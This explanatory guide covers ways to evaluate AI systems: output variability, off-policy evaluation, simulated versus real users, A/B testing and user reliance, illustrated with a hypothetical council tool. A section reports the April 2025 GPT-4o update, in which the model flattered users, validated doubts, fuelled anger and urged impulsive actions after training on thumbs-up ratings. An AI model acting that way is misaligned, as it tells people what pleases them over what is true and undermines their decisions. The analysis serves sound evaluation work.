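Embedding measures and measures based on labelled ideas can give different impressions of how much responses vary. When the researchers told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the responses became much more varied by embedding measures. Among the responses that could be labelled, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been due to chance. The researchers did not measure whether the metaphors were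 good.

Asking several models may not help much either. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes a test in which 12 leading models proposed hypotheses to extend a research paper. Using several models added only limited variety compared with asking one model repeatedly. That test also relied on embedding similarity, so the hypotheses may have scored as similar partly because every model was given the same paper.

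Embedding similarity is even less suitable for facts because, like BERTScore, it can miss a wrong month. For the council tool, the builder should compare dates, votes and instructions separately, and measure variety only where residents would want responses to differ.

### Recommendation lists that rarely repeat

While *Artificial Hivemind* found too much similarity, a study of shopping recommendations seemed to find too little. SparkToro, which sells audience research software, published the study in January 2026 with Gumshoe, which sells tools for tracking how often AI systems mention a brand. About 600 volunteers gave ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search 12 fixed prompts about topics such as chef's knives, headphones and cancer hospitals. According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query*, they ran the prompts 2,961 times. ChatGPT and Google each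 returned the same list of brands less than 1% of the time. Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time* puts the odds of getting the same list in the same order at about 1 in 1,000.

An exact match is a very strict test for a long list. Search Engine Land's *What repeated ChatGPT runs reveal about brand visibility* describes a follow-up in which Mike Sonders ran 12 prompts about business software 100 times each. On average, a prompt produced about 10 brands per response and 44 different brands across its 100 responses, about five of which appeared in at least 80% of the responses. Suppose a system always names the same five brands and picks another five at random from the remaining 39. It could produce 575,757 different lists, so it would almost never repeat one, even though any two lists would share at least half their brands.

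SparkToro's own results include such stable recommendations. In SparkToro's *Office Hours* (2026), co-founder Rand Fishkin reports that City of Hope, a cancer hospital, appeared in 69 of 71 ChatGPT responses but came first in only about a third of them. His conclusion that positions in these lists are random may go too far, because each hospital in a randomly ordered list of ten would come first only 10% of the time. But someone who assumes that the first hospital is the best would often get a different answer by asking again.

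Overlap is more informative than exact repetition. The usual measure, the Jaccard overlap, divides the number of items two lists share by the number of distinct items across both. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews 117 real shopping questions, three times each. The average overlap between repeats was 0.18 for ChatGPT, 0.29 for Gemini and 0.42 for AI Overviews. At 0.18, two lists of five products share only one or two. The true overlaps are somewhat higher, because the researchers counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products.

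*Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026) reports overlaps of 0.79 to 0.84, but these are for brands. Two lists that name different Samsung phones share a brand but not a product, which may explain part of the difference. The builder therefore has to decide what counts as the same recommendation before measuring how often recommendations change.

These figures don't measure how good the recommendations were. Twenty different knives may all be excellent, and a system that recommended the same poor hospital every time would still be consistent. To measure quality, someone who knows the field would have to judge how well each recommendation suits the person who asked. Variation among good hospitals might be harmless, but an unsuitable hospital in one list out of ten would be a serious fault, and a single run would probably miss it.

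The variation shows how much weight a single recommendation deserves. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that ChatGPT stated a personal preference, such as "my pick", in 79% of responses that recommended products, compared with 7% for Gemini. ChatGPT's lists also changed the most between repeats. A shopper who sees only one response could easily think the stated preference is firmer than it is.

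### How often to ask, and in which words

*The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for repeated questions about brands, describes the question of how many repetitions are needed as "largely unanswered". The number depends on how precise the estimate has to be. If a brand appears in half of 100 responses, the 95% interval for its true share is about 40% to 60%. Sonders suggests five runs as a practical minimum for telling whether a brand appears rarely, sometimes or at least 80% of the time. But a brand with a true share of 60% would appear in at least four of the five responses about a third of the time, and so be wrongly placed in the top group.

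Five runs are also weak evidence that a particular summary is safe. If the tool produced an acceptable summary of a meeting only 55% of the time, all five summaries would still be acceptable in about 5% of five-run tests. The builder can learn more by combining results from many meetings, as in the comparison of versions A and B.

The timing and setting of the runs also affect the results. SparkToro's volunteers used their own accounts and settings, so some of the variation may reflect differences between users. Sonders used the free version of ChatGPT without logging in and still got changing lists. Runs on a single afternoon can miss changes that come with a new model version, so the builder should spread them over several days and record the version. The builder should also test the tool that residents use. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent the same questions to the public version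 of ChatGPT and to the version for software developers, less than a third of a second apart. On average, only 12% of the websites that either version displayed as sources appeared in both.

Residents won't all use the builder's wording, either. SparkToro asked 142 people how they would request headphones for a relative who travels, and almost no two prompts were alike. Although everyone wanted the same thing, the prompts' average similarity was 0.081, lower than that of the randomly paired responses in *Artificial Hivemind*. The two studies may have used different embedding models, which is another reason not to interpret a similarity score on its own. The recommendations varied much less than the prompts. Search Engine Journal reports that Bose, Sony, Sennheiser and Apple each appeared in 55% to 77% of 994 responses.

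That result covers well-known brands of headphones, and the builder can't assume it holds for council business. One resident may ask whether the rezoning went through, and another may ask what the council decided about the empty lot on her street. The tool can phrase its answers differently, but both residents should learn that the council approved the rezoning by five votes to four.

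## Testing in real use and deciding on release

Repeated runs show how much the council tool's responses vary, but to learn what residents do with those responses, the builder needs records of people using the tool or a new experiment with live users.

### Recommendations that nobody saw

The builder sees clicks only on the meetings that the tool recommended, just as a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid their loans. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) describe this problem in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*. For news on Yahoo's front page, the log recorded a reader's reaction only to the article on display.

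One offline evaluation takes the meetings residents clicked on last year and counts how many a new version would also have recommended. This favours versions that resemble the old one. If the old version never recommended the parks board, that board's meetings have no clicks, so a new version that recommends them gets no credit, even if many residents would have gone. Evaluating with logs from the system in use therefore underestimates a new system wherever their recommendations differ. Kong, Abbasi and colleagues (2026), in *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix*, describe the same bias in choosing artwork for films and series.

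The remedy is to show some recommendations at random and record each resident's chance of seeing them. In an invented example, the tool recommends a planning meeting to a random 100 of 1,000 residents, and 3 of them click. Everyone had a 10% chance of seeing the recommendation, so each click counts as 1/0.1 = 10 clicks. Showing it to all 1,000 residents would therefore bring an estimated 30 clicks, a rate of 3%. The 95% interval for that rate runs from about 1% to 8.5%, and one more click would have raised the estimate to 4%.

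Dividing 3 by 100 would have given the same answer because everyone had the same chance. The weights matter when the chances differ. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the old version showed the meeting mostly to homeowners.

| | Homeowners | Renters | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Chance of seeing the meeting | 50% | 10% | |
| Saw it | 250 | 50 | 300 |
| Clicked | 20 | 1 | 21 |
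| Clicks after weighting | 20/0.5 = 40 | 1/0.1 = 10 | 50 |

The raw click rate is 21/300, or 7%, but the estimate for showing the meeting to everyone is 50/1,000, or 5%. In general,

estimate = (1/n) × Σ mᵢ × rᵢ / pᵢ

Here n is the number of occasions, mᵢ is 1 if the old version did what the new one would have done and 0 otherwise, rᵢ is 1 for a click and 0 for none, and pᵢ is the recorded probability that the old version would do what it did. The estimate is correct on average, but small values of pᵢ make it unstable. One more click from a renter would raise it from 5% to 6%, while one more from a homeowner would raise it only to 5.2%.

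Li and colleagues used a simpler version for articles that Yahoo had chosen entirely at random. They kept the log records where the new algorithm would have picked the same article and ignored the rest. With 20 possible meetings, about one record in 20 would match, so the council tool's builder would need about 20,000 random recommendations to get 1,000 usable ones.

Weighting can't help if the old version never varied what it showed, because every alternative had zero chance of appearing. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) reports that existing methods are severely biased in that case. To avoid this problem, Netflix shows randomly chosen artwork to a small share of its traffic and records the exact probabilities. Kong and colleagues consider this the most important step in getting offline scores to track live results.

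Such scores can still mislead. One new system that Kong and colleagues tested raised the offline score by 2.2% and 1.7% on two of five artwork formats, but in a live test it changed Netflix's main measure of discovery by 0.02%, which was indistinguishable from zero. Another system raised the offline score by 5.7% on one format and improved the live measure by 0.127%. *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (2026) describes the usual practice of screening out weak candidates with offline scores and then making the final choice with a live experiment.

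### Clicks and satisfaction

Even a perfect estimate of clicks doesn't show whether residents were glad they clicked. Many residents would click on a notice headed "Your street may close" and then find that it is about a different street.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models a user whose choices are sometimes impulsive and sometimes reflect what she values. A longer session would be a reasonable sign that she was benefiting more if she never acted on impulse, but impulse may keep her scrolling after the content has stopped being worth her time.

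In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) measured the gap between engagement and what users say they want on Twitter. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The algorithm ranks tweets by predicted engagement, such as replies and time spent, and Twitter's own experiments had found that it kept people on the platform longer. But when users rated whether they wanted to see tweets like these, the algorithm's selection scored only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the recent tweets. The political tweets it selected scored 0.18 standard deviations lower than the recent political tweets and were much angrier.

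Asking people what they want has drawbacks too. When Milli and colleagues reranked each user's roughly twenty tweets by stated preference, the top ten were less angry and less partisan, but the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other political side. With so few tweets to choose from, the result may not hold for a whole platform, but it suggests that a council tool that recommends only what residents say they like could stop telling them about hearings where their opponents will speak.

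The builder could count how many residents attend a recommended meeting, then ask a random sample of attendees whether the meeting was worth their time. The builder should also survey some residents who ignored the recommendation, since they may have had a good reason.

### Conversations change with each reply

A conversation is harder to test than a recommendation, because each reply affects what the user says next. A resident might ask why the council delayed the bike lane. If the tool's reply is "Which one?", she will probably name a street. If it explains the delay to the wrong lane, she may correct it, give up, or believe it. The builder can test the tool with stored transcripts, simulated users or live users.

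The builder can reuse a transcript by giving a new version the first part of an old conversation and grading its next reply. This requires few resources, and every version gets identical input. But the resident in the transcript was answering the old version. If that version had asked which bike lane she meant, the new one receives her answer without needing to ask. *TurnFlow* (2026) tested this shortcut against conversations in which a simulated user reacts to each reply. Reusing transcripts greatly raised or lowered scores, depending on which model had produced the transcripts.

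Simulated users, which are language models instructed to play a person with a particular goal, react to the system's responses. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared them with real people on customer-service tasks such as returning an order. The agent was always OpenAI's GPT-4o, but its success rate on the full set of 115 tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% depending on which model played the customer.

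The researchers then selected 18 tasks on which the agent had succeeded with simulated customers in 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of five runs, with three tasks at each level. Its average success rate was therefore 50% with simulated customers, and it was 45.2% with people in the United States. These averages are close, but the rates differed widely at some levels. On tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On those where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded with people 39.0% of the time. Chance explains some of the first difference, because an agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the second difference.

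The agent also succeeded more often with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%) than with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%). A builder that tested only with simulated customers could have missed this gap.

Simulated users are even less reliable for measuring satisfaction. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), simulated shoppers completed about as many tasks as real ones, in about as many turns, but chose different products and reported less satisfaction and trust. LLM judges, by contrast, overestimated satisfaction, so no single correction would fix both.

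Only tests with live users give direct evidence of what people will do, but recruiting users is slow and expensive, and a bad reply can harm them. The builder could run stored transcripts after every change to catch old mistakes, use simulated residents to look for new ones, and save live tests for versions that have passed both.

### Medical advice with and without a user

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* provides the clearest evidence of how much a user can change the result. The Oxford-led study, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the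 symptoms.

The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and repeated the experiment with language models playing the patients.

| | Models alone | With simulated patients | With people |
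|---|---|---|---|
| Named at least one relevant condition | 94.9% | 60.7% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | 57.3% | Under 44.2% |

People assigned a chatbot were no better at choosing what to do than people who used their own methods. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high among those who used their own methods.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, compared with 94.9% when they worked alone. People often left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in 9 of those 16 the user never mentioned any further symptoms. Many participants also left correct suggestions out of their final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, only about a third of them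 correct, and participants had no good way to tell which.

The models were inconsistent too. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Neither of the cheaper tests, medical exam questions and simulated patients, predicted these results. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about the relevant conditions while fewer than 20% of the people using it gave a correct answer. Results with simulated patients were only weakly related to what real people chose to do, and unrelated to the conditions they named.

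The table somewhat exaggerates the effect of conversation. The models alone received the whole scenario, neatly written by doctors, which no real patient could provide. Participants also listed only 1.33 conditions on average, fewer than the models had suggested, which gave them fewer chances to include a correct one. Finally, the participants were paid volunteers playing a role, and someone with a real headache might describe it better or might panic. Comparing the chatbot users with the group that used its own methods avoids the first two problems, and that comparison still showed no benefit from the chatbots.

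Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and current models are far more capable than the ones they tested. The newer models may also be better at asking for missing symptoms, but higher exam scores can't establish that.

Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) tested how well five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, judged how urgently a patient needs care. The models scored 6.4 percentage points higher on messages written as a patient might write them than in an exam format that didn't let the models ask questions. An artificial test can therefore underestimate a system as well as overestimate it, although this experiment had no live users.

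In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), 100 real patients talked to Google's AMIE system before an appointment. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and the human supervisors never had to stop a conversation. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the patients were better off.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) had a comparison group. In this Google study, 802 US adults prepared for a medical appointment with either a specially designed AI agent or a plain chatbot built on the same model. The agent gathered the patient's history and helped write a list of questions for the doctor. Patients rated the agent higher, as did clinicians who didn't know which system they were assessing. This suggests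 that a design which draws out missing information helps. But both groups used AI, and preparing for an appointment is a different task from deciding whether to call an ambulance. None of the three studies uses current models to repeat Bean and colleagues' comparison.

### What an A/B test can measure

An A/B test randomly gives some users one version of a system and the rest another, so any other differences between the groups are due to chance. Comparing people who use a tool with people who don't would be misleading. In the hospital experiment in *Directional AI Advice* (2026), patients used a chatbot before only 17.1% of the visits for which it was offered. Those who used it were more often young, male, employed and new to the hospital, and any of these differences could affect how their visits went.

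A fair comparison therefore includes everyone who received the offer, but this dilutes the measured effect. If the chatbot raised some outcome by 10 percentage points among those who used it, offering it would raise the group's average by only 1.7 points.

Small effects require many users. To have about a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference d between two shares near p, each group needs roughly

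n = 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

If about half of residents are satisfied, the council tool's builder needs 400 residents per version to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, and 10,000 per version to detect a difference of 2. Netflix can measure improvements of a tenth of a percent because its audience is so large. A city probably has too few users for that, so the tool's builder may have to rely more on reading individual conversations carefully.

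Many AI products also let users rate a response with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In a hypothetical A/B test with 1,000 residents per version, version A gets 40 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down, an approval rate of 80%, and version B gets 60 and 10, a rate of 86%. But more than 90% of residents in each group rated nothing, and version B may have gotten its extra 20 thumbs-up by telling opponents of the bus route that they were right.

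Like Arena's votes, these ratings reflect only what a user can see at the time, so they rarely reveal omissions. Rare harms are also easy to miss. If one conversation in 10,000 goes seriously wrong, a test with 5,000 conversations has a 61% chance of including no such conversation.

A short test can miss effects that appear only later. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes an experiment in which some people talked to an AI that sought a personal relationship and others to one that avoided it. The relationship-seeking AI lifted people's mood by 2.5 percentage points more, so a team running a short A/B test based on mood would have chosen it. But its benefit shrank over repeated sessions, and it did not improve longer-term wellbeing.

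### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into several of these problems at once when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy here means trying to please the user. OpenAI says the new version did this through flattery, and also by validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

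The update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of memory and user feedback. After a model's initial training, OpenAI improves it by having it write responses, scoring them with several reward signals, and making high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

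Before release, OpenAI tested the model with offline evaluations, safety evaluations, hands-on testing by experts and a small A/B test. The offline results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. The safety evaluations that could block a release focused mostly on misuse by malicious users, and no release test measured sycophancy. The expert testers didn't mention sycophancy either, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off".

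OpenAI chose to release the update despite these impressions, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the release |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the behaviour was not acceptable and changed the model's standing instructions |
| Monday 28 April | Began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
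| Friday 2 May | Published its detailed account |

User approval had been used both to train the model and to test it. If users tend to give a thumbs-up to responses that agree with them, training on those ratings makes the model more agreeable, and an A/B test that counts thumbs-up ratings then shows an improvement. The A/B test also included side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, but flattering responses could do well on those too. The good result was therefore weak evidence that the training had worked as intended.

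Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, quotes the AI researcher John Schulman's suggestion that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the request and judges the response. Thumbs-up data always comes from the person who wrote the request. For example, a user who describes her plan to quit her job then rates a response about herself. Lambert also suspects that the model learned to satisfy the new signal because it was the easiest to satisfy. This is plausible, but OpenAI published no experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes.

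An independent test would measure something that doesn't improve just because users approve of the answers. The builder of the council tool could ask it twice whether the new bus route will lengthen journeys, first as a resident who supports the route and then as one who opposes it. The tool should give the same journey times in both answers, even if the tone differs.

### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI said it would treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is only qualitative and A/B tests look good. It promised to give hands-on testing more weight, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It was already adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It had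 said little about this update because it expected the change to be minor.

Outsiders can easily check whether release notes describe known limitations, and they can compare sycophancy scores for successive models if OpenAI publishes them. The promise to block releases is harder to verify, because a model that OpenAI holds back may never become public, and outsiders can't tell from a released model whether a tester objected. A useful record would list the concerns testers raised about each release, what OpenAI did about them, and whether the concerns proved justified.

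The volunteers may not solve the original problem, because people who sign up to try new models are unlikely to be typical users and may enjoy flattery as much as anyone. They would help most if OpenAI asked them to describe what had changed and recruited some who use ChatGPT for personal advice, a use OpenAI admitted it had not focused on.

### A vague worry against good numbers

Before the release, OpenAI had a reasonable case for going ahead despite its testers' concerns. The A/B test reflected the reactions of actual users, while the testers were a small group of specialists with their own tastes. Any change in personality will feel wrong to somebody used to the old one. If every unexplained worry could stop a release, a company would rarely improve anything, and its staff could block changes they merely disliked. Lambert also raises the possibility that the new model was a better assistant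 for most purposes and failed only in personal reflection and debate.

One reason to wait was that no release test covered sycophancy, so good scores were no evidence that it was absent. Experienced testers can notice a problem before anyone has named it or written a test for it. A delay would also have been a small drawback compared with the possible harm to people who were relying on ChatGPT in a crisis, and returning to the old version can't undo advice that someone has already followed.

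Lambert quotes Amazon founder Jeff Bezos: "When the data and the anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right." That may be true, but people remember ignored warnings better when they came true. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine, and the right release decision depends partly on that number.

Suppose a builder has reviewed 100 updates, of which 10 had a serious fault (all figures are invented). Its testers were uneasy about 8 of the faulty updates and 18 of the 90 sound ones. An update that makes them uneasy has an 8/26, or 31%, chance of being seriously faulty. If a week's investigation would find any serious fault, the builder should delay the release when a faulty update would do more than 26/8 = 3.25 times as much harm as waiting.

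A good A/B result should reduce that 31% only if faulty updates tend to do badly in A/B tests.

| Sound updates that pass the A/B test | Faulty updates that pass | Chance of a fault if testers are uneasy but the test looks good |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 9% |
| 90% | 90% | 31% |
| 90% | 100% | 33% |

The first row covers faults that users notice and dislike, such as slow or garbled responses, so good test results are a strong reason to release the update despite the testers' worry. In the last row, users enjoy the fault, as they might with flattery, and good results make it slightly more likely that the fault is present. Before weighing the results against the worry, the builder should therefore ask whether the results would have been any worse if the testers were right.

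The builder also has options between releasing the update and holding it back indefinitely. If a clerk says that the council tool's new summaries feel "too cosy", the builder can ask her for the three that bothered her most and look for what they have in common. If all three leave out criticism of the council, the builder can run the old and new versions on forty past meetings and ask people to count the criticisms each summary reports, without telling them which version wrote it. This would take a few days and produce a result that others can check.

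If the clerk can't find an example, the builder should still decide by a date set in advance, because the worry could otherwise delay the release indefinitely. The builder could then give the new version to 5% of residents, have someone read their conversations, and keep the old version ready. Netflix did something similar when it made a larger change to its artwork. It kept a small group of members on the old system for a month so it could keep comparing the two after the release.

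## How users judge responses and decide what to rely on

Once the builder releases a version, each resident has to decide whether to act on its responses. She usually sees only one response, to a question she asked because she didn't know the answer, while the builder can compare repeated runs, check summaries against the minutes and count errors over hundreds of meetings. Most experiments on this decision use questions with a right answer, so that researchers can tell whether someone relied on a wrong response.

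### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 adults in the United States eight hard factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with a response from an AI system called Theta. The researchers had prepared the responses with ChatGPT and Perplexity, and made Theta wrong half the time. Some contained only an answer, and others added a one-paragraph explanation, three links to sources, or both. The table shows how often people's final answers agreed with Theta's.

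| Theta's response | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones. The first row looks odd because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study could answer, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible than the right ones.

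Sources without an explanation protected people best from wrong answers. But if people behaved the same way regardless of the system's accuracy, adding an explanation would lead to more correct final answers once the system was right more than about 57% of the time. With a system that was right 90% of the time, people would end up with the right answer 74% of the time if they saw both an explanation and sources, and 69% of the time if they saw only sources. They would still catch fewer of the system's mistakes with the explanation, 23% instead of 32%. A builder who counts only correct final answers could choose the format with the explanation without noticing this drawback.

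Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer, from 1 to 7. Explanations without sources averaged 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong, so these ratings did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. With sources, the averages were 5.99 and 5.44.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil was followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which put Brazil's share at roughly half. People still agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that came with a contradictory explanation, compared with 83.3% of those with a consistent one. However, the contradictions occurred in only three questions, and people may have found those answers easier to doubt for other reasons.

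Most participants (189 of 308) also never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open any. Some of that difference may exist because people who check sources differ from those who don't. Kim and colleagues also used real sources that were mostly accurate, which users can't always count on.

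Links can add credibility simply by being there, as several participants wrote. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found that people trusted answers with one citation more than answers with none, and that five citations raised trust no more than one did. People trusted random citations less than valid ones, so at least some readers must have noticed what the links were.

### Confidence without discrimination

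People can be too confident or not confident enough in AI answers on average. Separately, they can fail to distinguish good answers from bad ones. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured both problems. They showed 301 people the answers and explanations that language models gave to exam and trivia questions, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They compared these estimates with the probability that the model assigned to its answer, which users normally don't see.

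To measure discrimination, they used AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For example, if someone gives two right answers 90% and 70% confidence, and two wrong answers 80% and 60%, the right answer has the higher confidence in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

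The models' own probabilities had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but readers got very little of it from the explanations.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanation and how certain it sounded. Long explanations, typically 64 to 115 words depending on the model, made people more confident than short ones of 24 to 34 words, but didn't help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for responses of about nine words that gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure".

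People were less confident when a response began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am sure". When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal probability, people's confidence was more accurate and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But people's own answers to the exam questions didn't improve. Learning that an answer is doubtful doesn't give someone who knows little about the subject a better one, though a resident in that position could still phone the clerk.

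The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, and the researchers had selected questions that the models answered correctly only 50% to 63% of the time. Current models would do much better on the same questions, so blind agreement would mislead readers less often, but that doesn't show that readers are better at spotting the remaining errors. Kim and colleagues, who used explanations from the full GPT-4o, also found that an explanation made wrong answers more persuasive.

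### Two answers that disagree

Seeing more than one response could give users another kind of warning. Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, asked 252 people to read one, two or three passages by an AI assistant about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Correct passages named the United Kingdom and incorrect ones named Germany. Only about a fifth of people in a pilot study knew or guessed the answer. After reading, participants answered three comprehension questions and rated how capable the AI was.

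Passages that contradicted each other lowered people's opinion of the AI and raised their comprehension scores. Both effects were larger with two passages than with three, and three passages could leave readers worse off on both measures. Two passages seem to be enough to make people read carefully, and a third may just add more text to read. This fits the result with Theta, where a contradiction within a single response also made people more cautious.

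In this experiment, a conflict always meant that one of the passages was wrong. Two summaries of a council meeting can also differ in harmless ways, such as which item comes first, and a resident who reads every difference as a sign of error will trust the tool too little. The council tool could show her two versions and mark only the facts that differ.

### Seeing a source and being able to judge by it

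A user can settle a question about Brazil's population in seconds with a web page that gives the figure, but few sources are that convenient. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the source is on the screen but may be hard to use.

Researchers told 306 people, nearly all native English speakers, that a system called TransLingo would translate a text into Chinese and back into English, so they could compare the original with the result side by side. In fact, the researchers had prepared all the texts. Half of the groups read two simple stories, and the other half read two passages from a nineteenth-century translation of Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*, with sentences averaging 72 words. Each person saw one of two versions of the result. ChatGPT wrote the first to be easy to read, and a researcher made the second by restoring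 content that the first had dropped or simplified.

| Original | Version | Overlap with the original's content words | Quality, 1 to 7 | Trust, 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple stories | Easy to read | 0.38 | 5.27 | 6.70 |
| Simple stories | More faithful | 0.71 | 5.85 | 7.43 |
| *Meditations* | Easy to read | 0.14 | 5.21 | 6.73 |
| *Meditations* | More faithful | 0.45 | 5.23 | 6.57 |

For the stories, people rated the more faithful version 0.58 points higher. For the *Meditations*, the difference was only 0.02, even though the easy version had lost most of the original's vocabulary and readers had the original in front of them. The 95% interval, from −0.38 to 0.41, is wide enough to allow a modest preference for either version.

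Mao and colleagues call this an evaluability gap, meaning that people can see a source without being able to use it to judge the response. To do that, a reader has to find the relevant part of the source, understand it, and notice what the response changed or left out. This is easy when the source is a short story about a village. But if the source is a work of Stoic philosophy, she may understand only the response's simplified version, and so be unable to check it against the original.

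The experiment doesn't prove that this is what happened. The form asked for only one rating of overall quality, so readers may have noticed that the easy version of the *Meditations* had lost a lot and liked it anyway. There were only two texts of each kind, and they differed in genre and age as well as difficulty. Each person saw only one version, so nobody chose between them. The researchers also tested the two versions in different periods between August 2023 and February 2025, while the public was getting used to AI. But a general change in attitudes would have affected both stories and philosophy, so it can't easily explain why the faithful version did better only for the stories.

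Links from the council tool's summaries to the minutes let residents check the votes a summary reports, but they don't show what it leaves out. The tool could show these omissions by listing every agenda item and marking the ones the summary skipped. Mao and colleagues suggest testing indicators of this kind, along with separate ratings for readability and faithfulness.

### What people had heard about the model

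Readers also bring their own opinions. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) randomly gave each of 162 people one of six models, three from OpenAI and three from Anthropic. The weakest were GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, and the strongest were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Before starting, everyone read a page that introduced a model by name, with its release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third of the participants read an accurate page about the model they would use, another third read about a better model (the oversold group), and the rest read about a worse one (the undersold group).

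They then worked with the model on three tasks: recreating a picture, writing a message to apply for a sales job, and inventing funny phrases to fit sets of initials.

Before the tasks, the oversold group rated their model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 and the undersold group rated theirs at 4.79. Afterwards the gap was smaller, but the oversold group still gave higher ratings, even though their models were worse. Two thirds of the oversold group used the weakest model in its family and none used the strongest, while two thirds of the undersold group used the strongest and none used the weakest.

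Stronger models led to better work, while the model's description made no detectable difference to the work's quality, which GPT-5 graded with a rubric. The quality of a person's work hardly predicted how their opinion of the model changed. The table gives the correlations.

| | Change in rated usefulness and ease of use | Change in rated intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
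| Gain in confidence about doing the tasks with the model | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |

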